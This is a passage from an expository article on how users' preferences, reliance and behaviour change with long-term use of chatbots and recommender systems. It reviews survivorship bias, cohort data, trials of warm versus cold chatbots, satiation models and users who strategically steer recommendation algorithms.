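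*Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (2025) also lets the number of content providers change and makes the value of their content depend on audience size. On the cooking app, an influx of barbecue fans might attract better barbecue cooks, and Ana, who had ignored the earlier barbecue videos, might start watching the new ones. The change in the population would then have caused a change in individual users, so a developer who corrected only for the new mix of users would still make wrong predictions about Ana.

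*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) uses the mathematics of competing populations from biology to study how a deployed classifier alters the long-run mix of its users. It concludes that learning may drive a population into states that would otherwise be unfavourable unless somebody intervenes. The analysis places each user in exactly one group, which is a strong assumption because someone may like both baking and barbecue. These works explain how the mix might evolve, but a developer would still have to measure how quickly real users leave. Even the two-sided platform paper's experiment with real-world data simulates how the population develops.

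### Do long-standing users learn, or do the others leave?

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared conversations from November 2025 and February 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product. Between those months, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the change: people were moving their coding from Claude.ai to other Anthropic products, students in some countries were on winter break, and a rise in sign-ups from around February brought in more casual users. Only the last is a change of population in the usual sense. The holidays could account for a good part of the rise in personal use. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations. If students had brought less of it and all other use had stayed the same, the personal share would have risen to 38%, which is three points of the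 seven-point rise.

The calendar affects usage on shorter scales too. In its June 2026 report on Claude usage, Anthropic found that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests about taxes were eight times as common on the day before the US filing deadline as on an average day in May. Presumably very few people's preferences change every weekend and change back on Monday, so a preference dynamics model that treated each swing in behaviour as a change in preferences would learn dynamics that don't exist.

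*Learning curves* also compares users by tenure. Claude judged conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for newer users. The longer-standing users might have brought easier tasks, so Anthropic compared users within the same narrowly defined task, and the gap shrank to about 3 points. When it also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country, the gap was about 4 points.

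This may be learning by doing, since people could well get better at using Claude with practice. But Anthropic also suggests that early adopters may have been more technical to begin with, or that the gap may come from survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members who remain. The data don't include anyone who signed up a year earlier and then gave up.

Once its numbers have settled, the cooking app shows how large this effect can be. We assume that type A users find what they want in 80% of sessions and type B users in 64%, from their first day to their last.

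| Users | Type A | Type B | Share of type A | Average k | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined this month | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.20 | 72.0% |
| Tenure under six months, including new users | 234 | 147 | 61% | 0.18 | 73.8% |
| Tenure of six months or more | 266 | 20 | 93% | 0.11 | 78.9% |
| Everyone | 500 | 167 | 75% | 0.15 | 76.0% |

Long-standing users could succeed about five points more often than newer ones even if nobody had learned anything, because more skilled users may be more likely to stay. Comparing people within the same task would not remove this gap if more and less skilled users brought the same tasks. Anthropic's controls are careful, but they therefore can't distinguish learning from survivorship.

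The column for k contains a similar trap. New users have an average k of 0.20, and long-standing users one of 0.11. A developer looking at these averages might diagnose habituation, a weakening response under repeated exposure, when in fact the most responsive people had left. (If the slow movers left sooner, the error would run the other way, and long use would seem to make people easier to influence.)

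Hicke and Tomlinson's results make survivorship and early differences slightly more plausible in Claude's case. On Copilot, people who became heavy users completed more tasks from the beginning, and individuals barely improved. This evidence is limited because Copilot is a different product, the data came from two years earlier, and the measure of task completion was weak. Anthropic expects to distinguish between these explanations better as it gathers data over a longer period.

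Differences between newer and longer-standing users also don't reliably predict how overall usage will change. Usage of Claude.ai became more personal over time, partly because casual users kept arriving. Yet people who signed up a year earlier devote 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users, so usage would have become less personal if everyone had followed that pattern as they gained experience. On Copilot, by contrast, people who joined later brought more demanding tasks than those who joined earlier. Developers therefore can't assume that newcomers will change their product's user base in the same way as they changed another's.

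### The same cohorts, using ChatGPT differently

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the Copilot study. They analyzed OpenAI's records of consumer accounts and had a language model classify a sample of about 1.1 million messages. Between June 2024 and June 2025, messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total.

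Chatterji and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to changing use within cohorts, groups of users who started in the same period. The user base was changing rapidly at the time, and later cohorts did use ChatGPT less for work. But the non-work share among people who had joined by mid-2024 rose almost exactly as fast as the share among all users. If newcomers had caused most of the shift, the share among earlier users would have risen much more slowly.

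Messages per weekly active user also rose in every cohort, which the researchers attribute to better models and to people slowly discovering new uses. This average can also rise just because light users leave. Suppose a cohort has 50 people who send one message a day and 50 who send five. If 40 of the light users leave, the average rises from 3 to 4.3, although everyone who remains behaves as before. But the cohort's total would fall from 300 messages to 260, and ChatGPT's earliest cohort was sending more messages in total in 2025 than ever before. Departures can't raise the total, so some people in that cohort must have sent more messages or come back after a break.

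No such check is available for the kind of use. A cohort's work share can fall because its members change their habits or because those who used ChatGPT for work disappear from the data. The study covers only consumer plans, so someone whose employer bought a business plan could move all their work messages out of the data. Developers who switched to OpenAI's programming tools would also take work messages out of the data.

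A fall in work's share of messages also does not imply a falling interest in work. Work messages more than tripled over the year, from 213 million to 716 million a day, while other messages grew eightfold. A model that treated shares as preferences would show interest in work declining even as people sent far more work messages.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan with the same main title, finds that the split between work and other use has been stable since mid-2024 in all of them but Brazil. If its samples are typical, the global shift can't be an effect that long use has on everyone. But the samples may well be atypical. Work accounts for 18.5% of the Indian conversations, against 27% in the global figures, and the study attributes the lower share to the Indian group being younger and including more students.

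Even if the same people did change, cohort data can't reveal whether using ChatGPT changed them. Suppose the share of personal use depends on when someone signed up, how long they have used the system and what month it is:

share = a × sign-up month + b × tenure + c × calendar month.

Here a captures differences between cohorts, b the effect of longer use, and c everything that affects all users at once, such as a new model or the exam season. But the calendar month is always the sign-up month plus the tenure, so the equation is the same as

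share = (a + c) × sign-up month + (b + c) × tenure.

We can estimate a + c and b + c from the logs, but not a, b and c separately. If each cohort's personal share rises by two points a month, longer use may be adding two points (b = 2, c = 0), or outside events may be adding two points for everyone (b = 0, c = 2), in which case a is two points lower. Both explanations fit the logs equally well, so collecting more data of the same kind does not help.

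Sudden changes are easier to attribute to a cause. After ChatGPT gained new image-generation features in 2025, requests for images and other media spiked in April and then stayed above their old level. A jump on one date is unlikely to be an effect of tenure, because tenure increases gradually. Explaining a gradual trend requires an experiment with a comparison group, which no longer exists once everyone has the new version.

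Separating the effect of longer use from the effects of seasons and outside events matters a great deal for preventing manipulation. A preference dynamics model should capture the effect of longer use, while seasons and outside events belong in the baseline shift. A developer who attributes the whole trend to longer use would penalize the system for changes it did not cause, while one who attributes it all to the baseline shift would excuse changes the system did cause.

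### Following the same people is not enough

If cohort data don't show who has left, researchers can follow named individuals and ask them directly. But people drop out of surveys too, and not at random. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) surveyed Claude users and approached them again six months later. According to Diario TI's report *Anthropic* (2026), 2,192 people answered in March and 624 of them, about 28%, completed the follow-up in September. Those who had reduced their use of Claude dropped out more often.

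An average over the people who answered both surveys would therefore probably make Claude's users look more constant than they were. Anthropic could notice the problem because it also had account data. The two surveys alone could not have shown whether the missing people had stopped using Claude or had only stopped answering surveys.

Training data for a preference dynamics model can have the same flaw. If developers keep only histories of at least twenty weeks, so that the network has enough to learn from, it learns only from people who stayed that long. In the app described above, about three quarters of them would be slow movers, although the two types joined in equal numbers. Developers can reduce the bias by keeping the short histories and having the model also predict the probability that a person leaves at each step. The model could then forecast both who will still be using the system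 in six months and what those people will like. It would still have no information about how people's tastes changed after they left, because their logs end there.

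## How do repeated use and reliance change the people who stay?

People who keep using a system can enjoy it less over time and still find it harder to give up. On the cooking app, Ana's hundredth barbecue video probably delights her less than her first did, which is habituation. Meanwhile, she may no longer plan dinner without opening the app, which is reliance. Psychologists make a similar distinction between "liking", the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually move together, but in some addictions people want a thing more and more while liking it less. A preference dynamics model that stores only one number for each taste can't represent wanting that rises while liking falls.

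### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for this split in people who talked to a chatbot for a month. They altered the behaviour of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, with a steering vector. This is a list of numbers that pushes a model's replies in a chosen direction when added to its internal activity. Adding theirs made the replies more "relationship-seeking", with more humour, simulated emotion, self-disclosure and interest in the user. Subtracting it made them formal and distant. They did each at full and half strength, which gave two warm versions and two cold ones to compare with the unaltered model. In a test with 297 people, the versions seemed steadily warmer from full subtraction to full addition, and hardly less coherent.

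For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults and randomly assigned each to talk to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned the subject (emotional and personal matters, or UK policy) and whether the model had a memory of earlier conversations. After every conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100 for how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. Every Friday they also answered questions about their attachment to it. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a survey a month later.

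In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. About half of this came from the warm versions losing appeal, at 0.17 points per session, and the rest from the cold versions gaining 0.19. Ratings of helpfulness showed no such pattern. The warm versions were on average only 0.2 points ahead, and the difference did not change significantly over the month. (The subject did matter, since people came to find emotional conversations less helpful relative to those about policy.)

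The shrinking advantage is unusually clear evidence of a change within users, because neither departures nor outside events can easily explain it. About 91% of those who had at least one conversation were still taking part at the end, people dropped out at similar rates whichever version they had, and outside events affected everyone.

Attachment, by contrast, rose. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress by asking people how much they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. It was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and across all versions it rose by 1.92 points a week, slightly faster with the warm ones. But most of the rise came in the last week, so the weekly figure mixes growing attachment with sadness about soon losing access, and the trial can't fully separate the two. People also felt less understood over the month, by 1.70 points a week, which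 is not what one would expect from a deepening friendship.

Other measures also suggest that wanting grows. After four weeks, users of the warm versions rated their chance of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than users of the cold ones did, adjusted for their answers at the start. A single session had no detectable effect of this kind a month later. At the end of the study, participants could leave at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the model. In the four-week trial, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials.

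Kirk and colleagues fitted a trend in liking and a trend in separation distress for each participant. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%, while 14% came to like the model more without a rise in distress. The remaining 23% came to like it less but were more distressed at stopping. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person ends up in this last group. They estimate one more for every 11 when comparing people who discussed emotional matters with a warm version to people who discussed policy with a cold one. These groupings use only the direction of each trend, so they count tiny changes the same as large ones, and the last week's jump in distress will have tipped some people into the groups with rising distress. The 23% is therefore a rough figure, but it suggests that a model with one average trend for everybody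 would misdescribe many of them.

### What a model fitted on first sessions gets wrong

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers typically use to train chatbots, systematically overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. A model fitted to users' responses in the first sessions of this trial and then held constant would predict an 11-point advantage for the warm versions at session twenty, when the true advantage was 4 points. The advantage averaged 7.4 points over the whole month, so the model's forecast would be about 50% too high for that period.

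The separate forecasts for each kind of chatbot look much better than this. By session twenty, the model rates the warm versions about 3 points too high and the cold ones between 3 and 4 points too low. On a 100-point scale, a developer might well dismiss either error as noise. But the errors have opposite signs, so they add up when the developer compares the two. The warm versions were still ahead at session twenty, as the model predicted, but the smaller gap could change the developer's decision. A team that accepted some extra attachment in return for an 11-point gain might refuse it for a 4-point gain.

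The trial also shows how a new policy can take users outside the range of the old data. Engagement and attachment peaked when warmth was at half strength, and people liked the warmest version less. A preference model fitted only to colder chatbots would have learned that warmth increases appeal, and would have wrongly predicted a further increase from half to full strength. Developers seem to be making their chatbots warmer. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a multiplier of about 0.3, not far below the peak at 0.5.

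### Satiation as part of the state

Falling interest doesn't have to make a preference dynamics model stale. If the model's state includes how tired a user is of something, it can forecast the fall. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give a simple version. A bandit is a standard problem in which a system repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. In theirs, each option has a satiation level, which follows the rule

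satiation next step = γ × (satiation now + 1 if the system shows the option now) + noise,

and the reward from showing the option is

reward = b − h × satiation.

Here b is the reward when the option is fresh, h is how strongly satiation reduces that reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step. The table uses values from one of the paper's illustrations (b = 3, γ = 0.5 and h = 3) and leaves out the noise. The app shows Ana barbecue videos for four steps, pauses for three and then starts again.

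| Step | Barbecue shown? | Satiation | Reward from showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 3.00 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 5 | No | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| 6 | No | 0.47 | 1.59 |
| 7 | No | 0.23 | 2.30 |
| 8 | Yes | 0.12 | 2.65 |

Suppose the app showed barbecue only once every four steps before launch. Satiation would have mostly worn off before each showing, and the reward would have settled at 2.8. A model with no variable for satiation would learn that barbecue is worth 2.8 to Ana. If a new policy then showed it at every step, the reward would fall towards zero and the developers would mistake this for a change in her taste, as they mistook growing trust for drift in the earlier example.

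Estimating b, γ and h is difficult. If a policy always leaves the same gap between barbecue videos, its logs show only one reward, 2.8, which many combinations of the three numbers could produce. Leqi and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts by showing each option repeatedly, estimates the three numbers from how the rewards fall, and then plans. On a real app, this would mean deliberately boring users for a while. Logs in which the gaps happened to vary could provide some of the same information.

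The rebound can cause the same error in a preference dynamics model as the weekend swings in Claude usage. Ana's clicks on barbecue might drop after a heavy week and recover after a pause, while her underlying taste stays the same.

Satiation can't explain why people warmed to the cold chatbots, though. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, describe other effects that could. One is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar:

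next preference = preference + γ × (content shown − preference).

This is the rule that the type A and type B users followed earlier, with γ in place of k. Another is hedonic adaptation, in which people return to a personal baseline whatever they are shown:

next preference = preference + γ × (baseline − preference).

In both equations γ is a speed of change. If people's ratings of a chatbot, and not just their preferences, drift back to a baseline like this, then the ratings of warm and cold versions should converge from both sides, as they did in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A γ of about 0.05 per session would shrink an advantage of 11 points to 4 over nineteen further sessions. (This only illustrates the rule, since one free number can always be chosen to fit one ratio.)

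The experiments behind these equations are mostly very short. In one cited by Curmei and colleagues, each extra showing of a product's shape raised its rated attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. Curmei and colleagues warn that their models need checking against real data before being used in a real system. They also criticize the simulated users in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 experiment, because that work did not discuss whether the theory behind them applies to recommender systems. The criticism seems fair, and the short histories add to the problem, because ten steps may show mostly novelty and boredom.

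### Does reliance grow with use?

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month more emotionally dependent on it, even after adjustment for their earlier dependence. This is consistent with use building reliance, but participants chose how much extra time to spend, and those who were becoming dependent may have chosen to talk for longer. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

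The two trials seem to disagree about the effect of conversation topic. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points compared with conversations about policy, and the difference grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Fang and colleagues found that people given personal topics were slightly less dependent than people who could talk about anything. The results differ partly because the two teams measured different things. Kirk and colleagues' reliance score covers wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice, which people are naturally more likely to do after discussing their own lives than after debating policy. Fang and colleagues' scale covers distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues do not list separation distress, the measure closest to that scale, among the effects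 of emotional topics.

The comparison groups also differ. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how many minutes people talked each day, which may have removed part of the topic's effect, because people who could choose their topic talked for longer. Among those who talked longest, the difference between personal and open topics disappeared.

A later analysis of the same 981 people comes closest to measuring a change in preference. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report whom these people would choose to talk to about personal issues, before and after the month. The share who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The shift depended on what they had talked about:

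| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

A month of using a chatbot did not by itself make people want to confide in it. A preference dynamics model could learn this if it recorded the subject of the conversations, but not if it recorded only minutes of use.

These results call for some caution because the three groups differed more at the start than random assignment would normally produce. This is possibly because the study enrolled 2,539 people but analyzed only 981, after dropping those who missed tasks, missed surveys or used the chatbot too little. If personal topics put off people who disliked confiding in a machine, more of them would have dropped out of the personal-topics group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers, and the differences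 remained large. The study also measured what people said they would choose, not whom they later turned to.

In shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to share an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a stranger. Immediately afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Even people who had wanted a human shifted towards choosing AI after talking to an AI, although they mostly did not enjoy the conversation more than those who had talked to a human, so enjoyment and future choice again did not change together. It is unclear how long this effect lasts. In Kirk and colleagues' second trial, whether a person's single session had been with a warm or a cold version made no detectable difference a month later, though that is a narrower comparison than AI against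 human.

The strongest evidence against the idea that people want a companion chatbot more as they use it comes from a trial in which researchers followed up with participants after payments stopped. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health. Four weeks later, the researchers asked whether people had continued. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

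This conflicts with what Kirk and colleagues found when they asked people how sad they were to stop and what they might do in future. People's behavior once they were free to stop is a better measure of habit than those answers, but it doesn't quite measure reliance. Someone can play Wordle every morning and hardly mind missing it, and a person who rarely opens a companion app may still turn to it in every crisis. The average could also hide a minority like the 23% in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

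*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) also reports a mixed result. Dependence related to withdrawal rose by 18% in one of its two groups, and the sense of failing to cut down rose by 18% in the other. A researcher who had measured only one of these kinds of dependence would have found an increase in only one group.

Taking a system away might reveal more about reliance than asking people how they feel about it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* took one away for two weeks.

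In this 2026 experiment, loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more among people who gave up AI assistants than among people who kept them. This result is about loneliness, not reliance, but if most participants had depended on AI for company, we would have expected loneliness to rise among those who gave it up.

### Why the logs can look unchanged

These changes are compatible with the stable habits of individual Copilot users in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, because people can keep asking for the same things while their feelings about the system change. Such changes could be entirely missing from usage logs. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the researchers fixed the schedule and the broad subject of the conversations, so a log of who talked, when and about what would have looked much the same in week four as in week one. Over those weeks, though, the warm versions lost most of their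 advantage and separation distress rose. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people also talked for about five minutes a day, with little variation over the four weeks.

Participants in both trials were told how often to talk, which partly explains the steady usage. On an ordinary app, habituation might reduce use while reliance increases it, and the two effects could cancel out. Suppose how often Ana opens the cooking app depends on the sum of her liking for it and her reliance on it. In January her liking is 60 and her reliance is 10. By June her liking has fallen to 45 and her reliance has risen to 25. The sum is still 70, so she opens the app equally often.

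A method that infers preferences from behaviour would detect no change in Ana. If her reliance had risen to 35 instead, it would estimate that she liked the app more than ever. Here the choice model is out of date, because it uses a fixed link between liking and choosing, and reliance has changed that link. Refitting the dynamics on newer clicks wouldn't fix this. The developers would need a separate measure of liking, such as the ratings that Kirk and colleagues collected after each conversation.

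### How far four weeks can be extrapolated

Four weeks of data can show which way people's responses are moving in the first month, and roughly how fast, but they show much less about the sixth month. The three curves in the table all start with an 11-point advantage for the warm versions and fall to 4 points at session twenty. At one session every weekday, six months ends at session 130.

| Assumed path of the advantage | Session 10 | Session 20 | Session 40 | Session 130 |
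|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by the same amount each session | 7.7 | 4.0 | −3.4 | −36.5 |
| Shrinks by the same fraction each session | 6.8 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Settles at a lasting advantage of 3 points | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

Within the trial, the three curves differ by roughly two points at most. The 95% confidence interval for the average advantage over the whole month is about four points wide, so it would be hard to tell from the data which curve is right. By session forty, the curves give different predictions of which chatbot people prefer. Kirk and colleagues fitted a straight line, which summarizes twenty sessions reasonably well but gives an absurd prediction when extended to six months.

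Separation distress is even less safe to extrapolate. At 1.92 points a week, someone who started at 50 would reach the top of the scale after 26 weeks. Most of the rise also came just before people lost access, so users of a product with no end date might show little increase until the company changed or withdrew the product.

The researchers also paid the participants to come back. Ordinary users can leave when they tire of a product, and those who become attached to it can talk for hours instead of ten minutes. In a real product, habituation and reliance would therefore affect who remains as well as how they respond.

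Longer studies run into this problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and contacted them again about a year later. Only 439 answered, and 108 of them, about a quarter, no longer used chatbots at all, so reliance evidently does not keep growing in everyone. The study corrects statistically for the people who didn't answer, but it did not assign anyone to use a companion, so it can't show what a year of use does to a person. To learn that, a developer would need a trial like Kirk and colleagues' that ran for many months and kept measuring people after they stopped.

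## What happens when users learn how the system works and act on it?

People who use a system for months also learn how it works. They may get better at asking for what they want, as when Ana learns which words bring up recipes she can cook. They may also try to steer what the system infers about them, as when she skips a video she would enjoy so that the app won't send her more like it. Either habit can change what she types and clicks while her tastes stay the same, and a model that infers preferences from behaviour may then wrongly infer that her tastes have changed. The evidence that people get better at asking comes from chatbot logs, and the best evidence that they try to steer the system comes from an experiment with a music player.

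### How people settle into ways of asking

Suppose the cooking app has a search box. In January Ana types "barbecue", gets recipes that need a garden, and clicks on one result in ten. By March she has learned to add "indoor", and she clicks on four in ten. She likes barbecue as much as before, but a model that uses only how often she clicks on barbecue would count the increase as the app strengthening her taste for it.

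If this kind of learning ends within a week, developers can mostly wait it out, but if it continues for years, the logs will keep recording behavior that looks like a change in taste but isn't. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied how long it lasts, using 139,535 WildChat conversations that 7,955 users held between April 2023 and May 2024. They used a version of the data that splits each opening message into the request ("a template email for school") and the wording around it ("please", "I need", "can you"). They then converted each part into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how much a user's messages differed from one conversation to the next.

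People mostly settled on a few ways of phrasing requests early on, while they kept finding new things to ask for. The researchers fitted curves to data from the 2,032 people who had held at least ten conversations over at least 15 days. On those curves, the average person has tried about two ways of phrasing a request after five conversations and between three and four after twenty. Over the same stretch, the number of different kinds of request rises from about four to about fourteen, in almost a straight line. A comparison of quarters, like the one in the Copilot study, could easily miss this early learning.

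Settling is not the same as improving. WildChat holds no record of whether people got what they wanted, so the study can't show that anyone's requests became more effective. If people were all learning what works best, we might expect their wording to become more alike, and it didn't. The distance between different users' phrasing stayed at about 0.156, while the distance between one user's successive phrasings fell from about 0.11 to 0.08. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a chatbot gives a passable answer to almost any wording, so people have little reason to look for a better one. (Longer-standing Claude users do have more successful conversations, but this may only reflect who stayed.)

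Early wording also predicted later wording. People who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Some people are more polite than others, and the researchers tried to allow for this with a regression that gives each user their own baseline tendency to use a word. But writing "please" early is itself a sign of that tendency, so the regression can't reliably separate a habit people formed while using the chatbot from politeness they already had.

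Users who varied their wording more at the start kept using the chatbot for longer. Each 0.01 increase in the average distance between a person's first few phrasings was associated with an expected period of use about 5% longer. Experimenting may have helped people find the chatbot useful, or people with many uses for it may have both varied their wording and stayed. Whatever the reason, long-term users will include a higher proportion of early experimenters than newcomers do, which is another form of selective retention.

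All these results are correlations. They are also limited by the WildChat data, in which each hashed IP address stands for one person and the users are not typical of ordinary chatbot users.

### A model update can restart the learning

WildChat offered only GPT-3.5 at first and added GPT-4 in October 2023. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had more than three conversations with each model. By their last few conversations with GPT-3.5, their wording had become nearly uniform. But their first few messages to GPT-4 differed from their last GPT-3.5 messages by 0.1 to 0.2, about as much as a beginner's messages differ from each other.

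The researchers interpret this as renewed exploration. That seems likely, but their measure compares wording before and after the switch, so someone who immediately swapped one fixed phrase for another would also score highly without exploring. These people had also chosen to try GPT-4, possibly because they had a new kind of task or felt like experimenting, and the comparison includes no similar group who stayed with GPT-3.5.

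Still, users who have settled into a system may start adapting again when it changes. A developer might check a preference dynamics model on experienced users, find that their behaviour is stable, and then replace the language model underneath the product. If users adapt to the new model, the preference model can go out of date even if nobody's tastes have changed and the new system is no more persuasive than the old one. This error is hard to spot because users change their wording at the same time as the new system may be changing their preferences.

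Most people don't choose when an update comes. Zhu and colleagues mention the release of GPT-5 in 2025, when OpenAI abruptly withdrew GPT-4o and some users complained that their usual ways of prompting no longer worked as well. Keeping a random half of users on the old model for a month would show how much of the change in behaviour the update caused, although the developers would still have to work out how much of that reflected a change in users' preferences.

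### When a click is also an instruction

Designers of recommender systems usually assume that a person's reaction to an item depends only on the item, not on the algorithm that chose it. For example, Ana would be equally likely to click on a certain barbecue video whichever policy showed it to her. Carroll and colleagues made the same assumption in the choice model of their 2022 method. Their simulated users took the future into account when their tastes changed, but not when they clicked.

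Real users may look ahead when they click. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe this with a simple model. A user who responds to an item Z with behaviour B, such as watching it or pressing "like", gets a payoff U(Z, B). A naive user picks whatever gives the highest payoff now:

choose B to maximise U(Z, B).

A strategic user knows that today's behaviour affects tomorrow's items, and picks a way of behaving that does best over all T items still to come:

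choose a rule for B to maximise the expected value of U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T).

To act on how a recommender system works, a user needs some belief about how the algorithm turns past behaviour into new recommendations. The user will act on this belief even if it is quite wrong.

Cen and colleagues give the example of someone who would enjoy a cat video but fears that watching it will fill their feed with cats. Suppose Ana faces a similar choice about a barbecue video that is worth 0.6 to her now. She believes that a click will bring ten similar videos, each worth −0.1 to her because it would replace something she would like more. Clicking is therefore worth 0.6 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.4, and she skips the video. The app's model assumes that she is naive, so it records a dislike she does not have.

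The size of the error depends on what she expects the app to do. The table assumes she chooses between clicking and skipping by a conditional logit with β = 5 and that skipping is worth zero. The last column gives the value a model would infer from many such choices if it were given β and treated her as naive.

| Similar videos Ana expects after a click | Worth of clicking | Chance that she clicks | Value the model infers |
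|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 95% | 0.6 |
| Three | 0.3 | 82% | 0.3 |
| Ten | −0.4 | 12% | −0.4 |

Now suppose the developers change the app so that a click brings three similar videos instead of ten. Ana notices and starts clicking on barbecue videos. A barbecue video has been worth 0.6 to her throughout, but the model's estimate of her taste rises from −0.4 to 0.3, which makes it look as if the new policy changed her from disliking barbecue to liking it.

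Refitting on newer clicks won't remove this error. The model would correctly estimate that clicking is now worth 0.3 to Ana, but it would still have the wrong value for the video. This is the Lucas critique applied to the choice model. A policy can change what people's clicks mean even if it has no effect on how their tastes develop.

### Testing for it with a music player

Since logs don't show why people click, Cen and colleagues built a music player and changed what people believed about it without changing how it chose songs. They recruited 750 people online and analysed results from 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extremely unusual ways. Participants listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart each song. The player picked songs at random, whatever the listener did.

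The naive rule doesn't depend on the number of items to come or on the user's belief about the algorithm, so a naive user should behave the same way when either changes. The experiment varied both. The researchers told a random half of the participants that the player would learn their taste and recommend music at the end, which gave them a reason to think ahead. They told the rest that the study was about what music the general population likes. Before the second session, they also hinted to some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, hinted to others that it would give more weight to dwell time (how long they listened to each song), and gave the rest no hint.

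People who expected recommendations pressed "like" or "dislike" for 3.6 more songs in the second session than those who did not. They also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent about 18% less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to give the algorithm more information about themselves. A model that treats dwell time as enjoyment would have predicted that they liked the songs less, even though the songs were assigned at random.

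The hints also affected how many songs people rated. People who believed the algorithm was tracking their likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who believed it was tracking their dwell time. The hint about dwell time had no clear effect on average listening time. It may have made people listen longer to some songs and less to others, as one would expect if they were trying to show a contrast, but this result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

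Cen and colleagues did not find that the hints had a larger effect on participants who expected recommendations, which fits less well with the idea that people followed the hints to get better recommendations. Some participants may instead have been helping the researchers by supplying the kind of data the algorithm was said to use. The researchers reply that people cut back on likes after the hint about dwell time, which never mentioned likes, and that many probably brought habits from Spotify that they kept up regardless of any reward. Both replies are reasonable, but the promise of recommendations is still the cleaner test, because each participant saw only one version of it and could hardly guess what the researchers were comparing.

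The experiment also doesn't show that people misrepresented their tastes. Someone who presses "like" more often because it now counts may be honest about every song. But even honest presses can put the choice model out of date, as reliance can, because people have changed how often they press the button for songs they like.

In the survey that followed, some participants described deliberately misrepresenting their preferences. The researchers asked whether people ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% described doing so in ordinary life, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. One participant pressed "like" on a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted more punk. Others left songs they enjoyed unliked so that similar ones would not take over the feed, opened links in private browsing, or kept several accounts.

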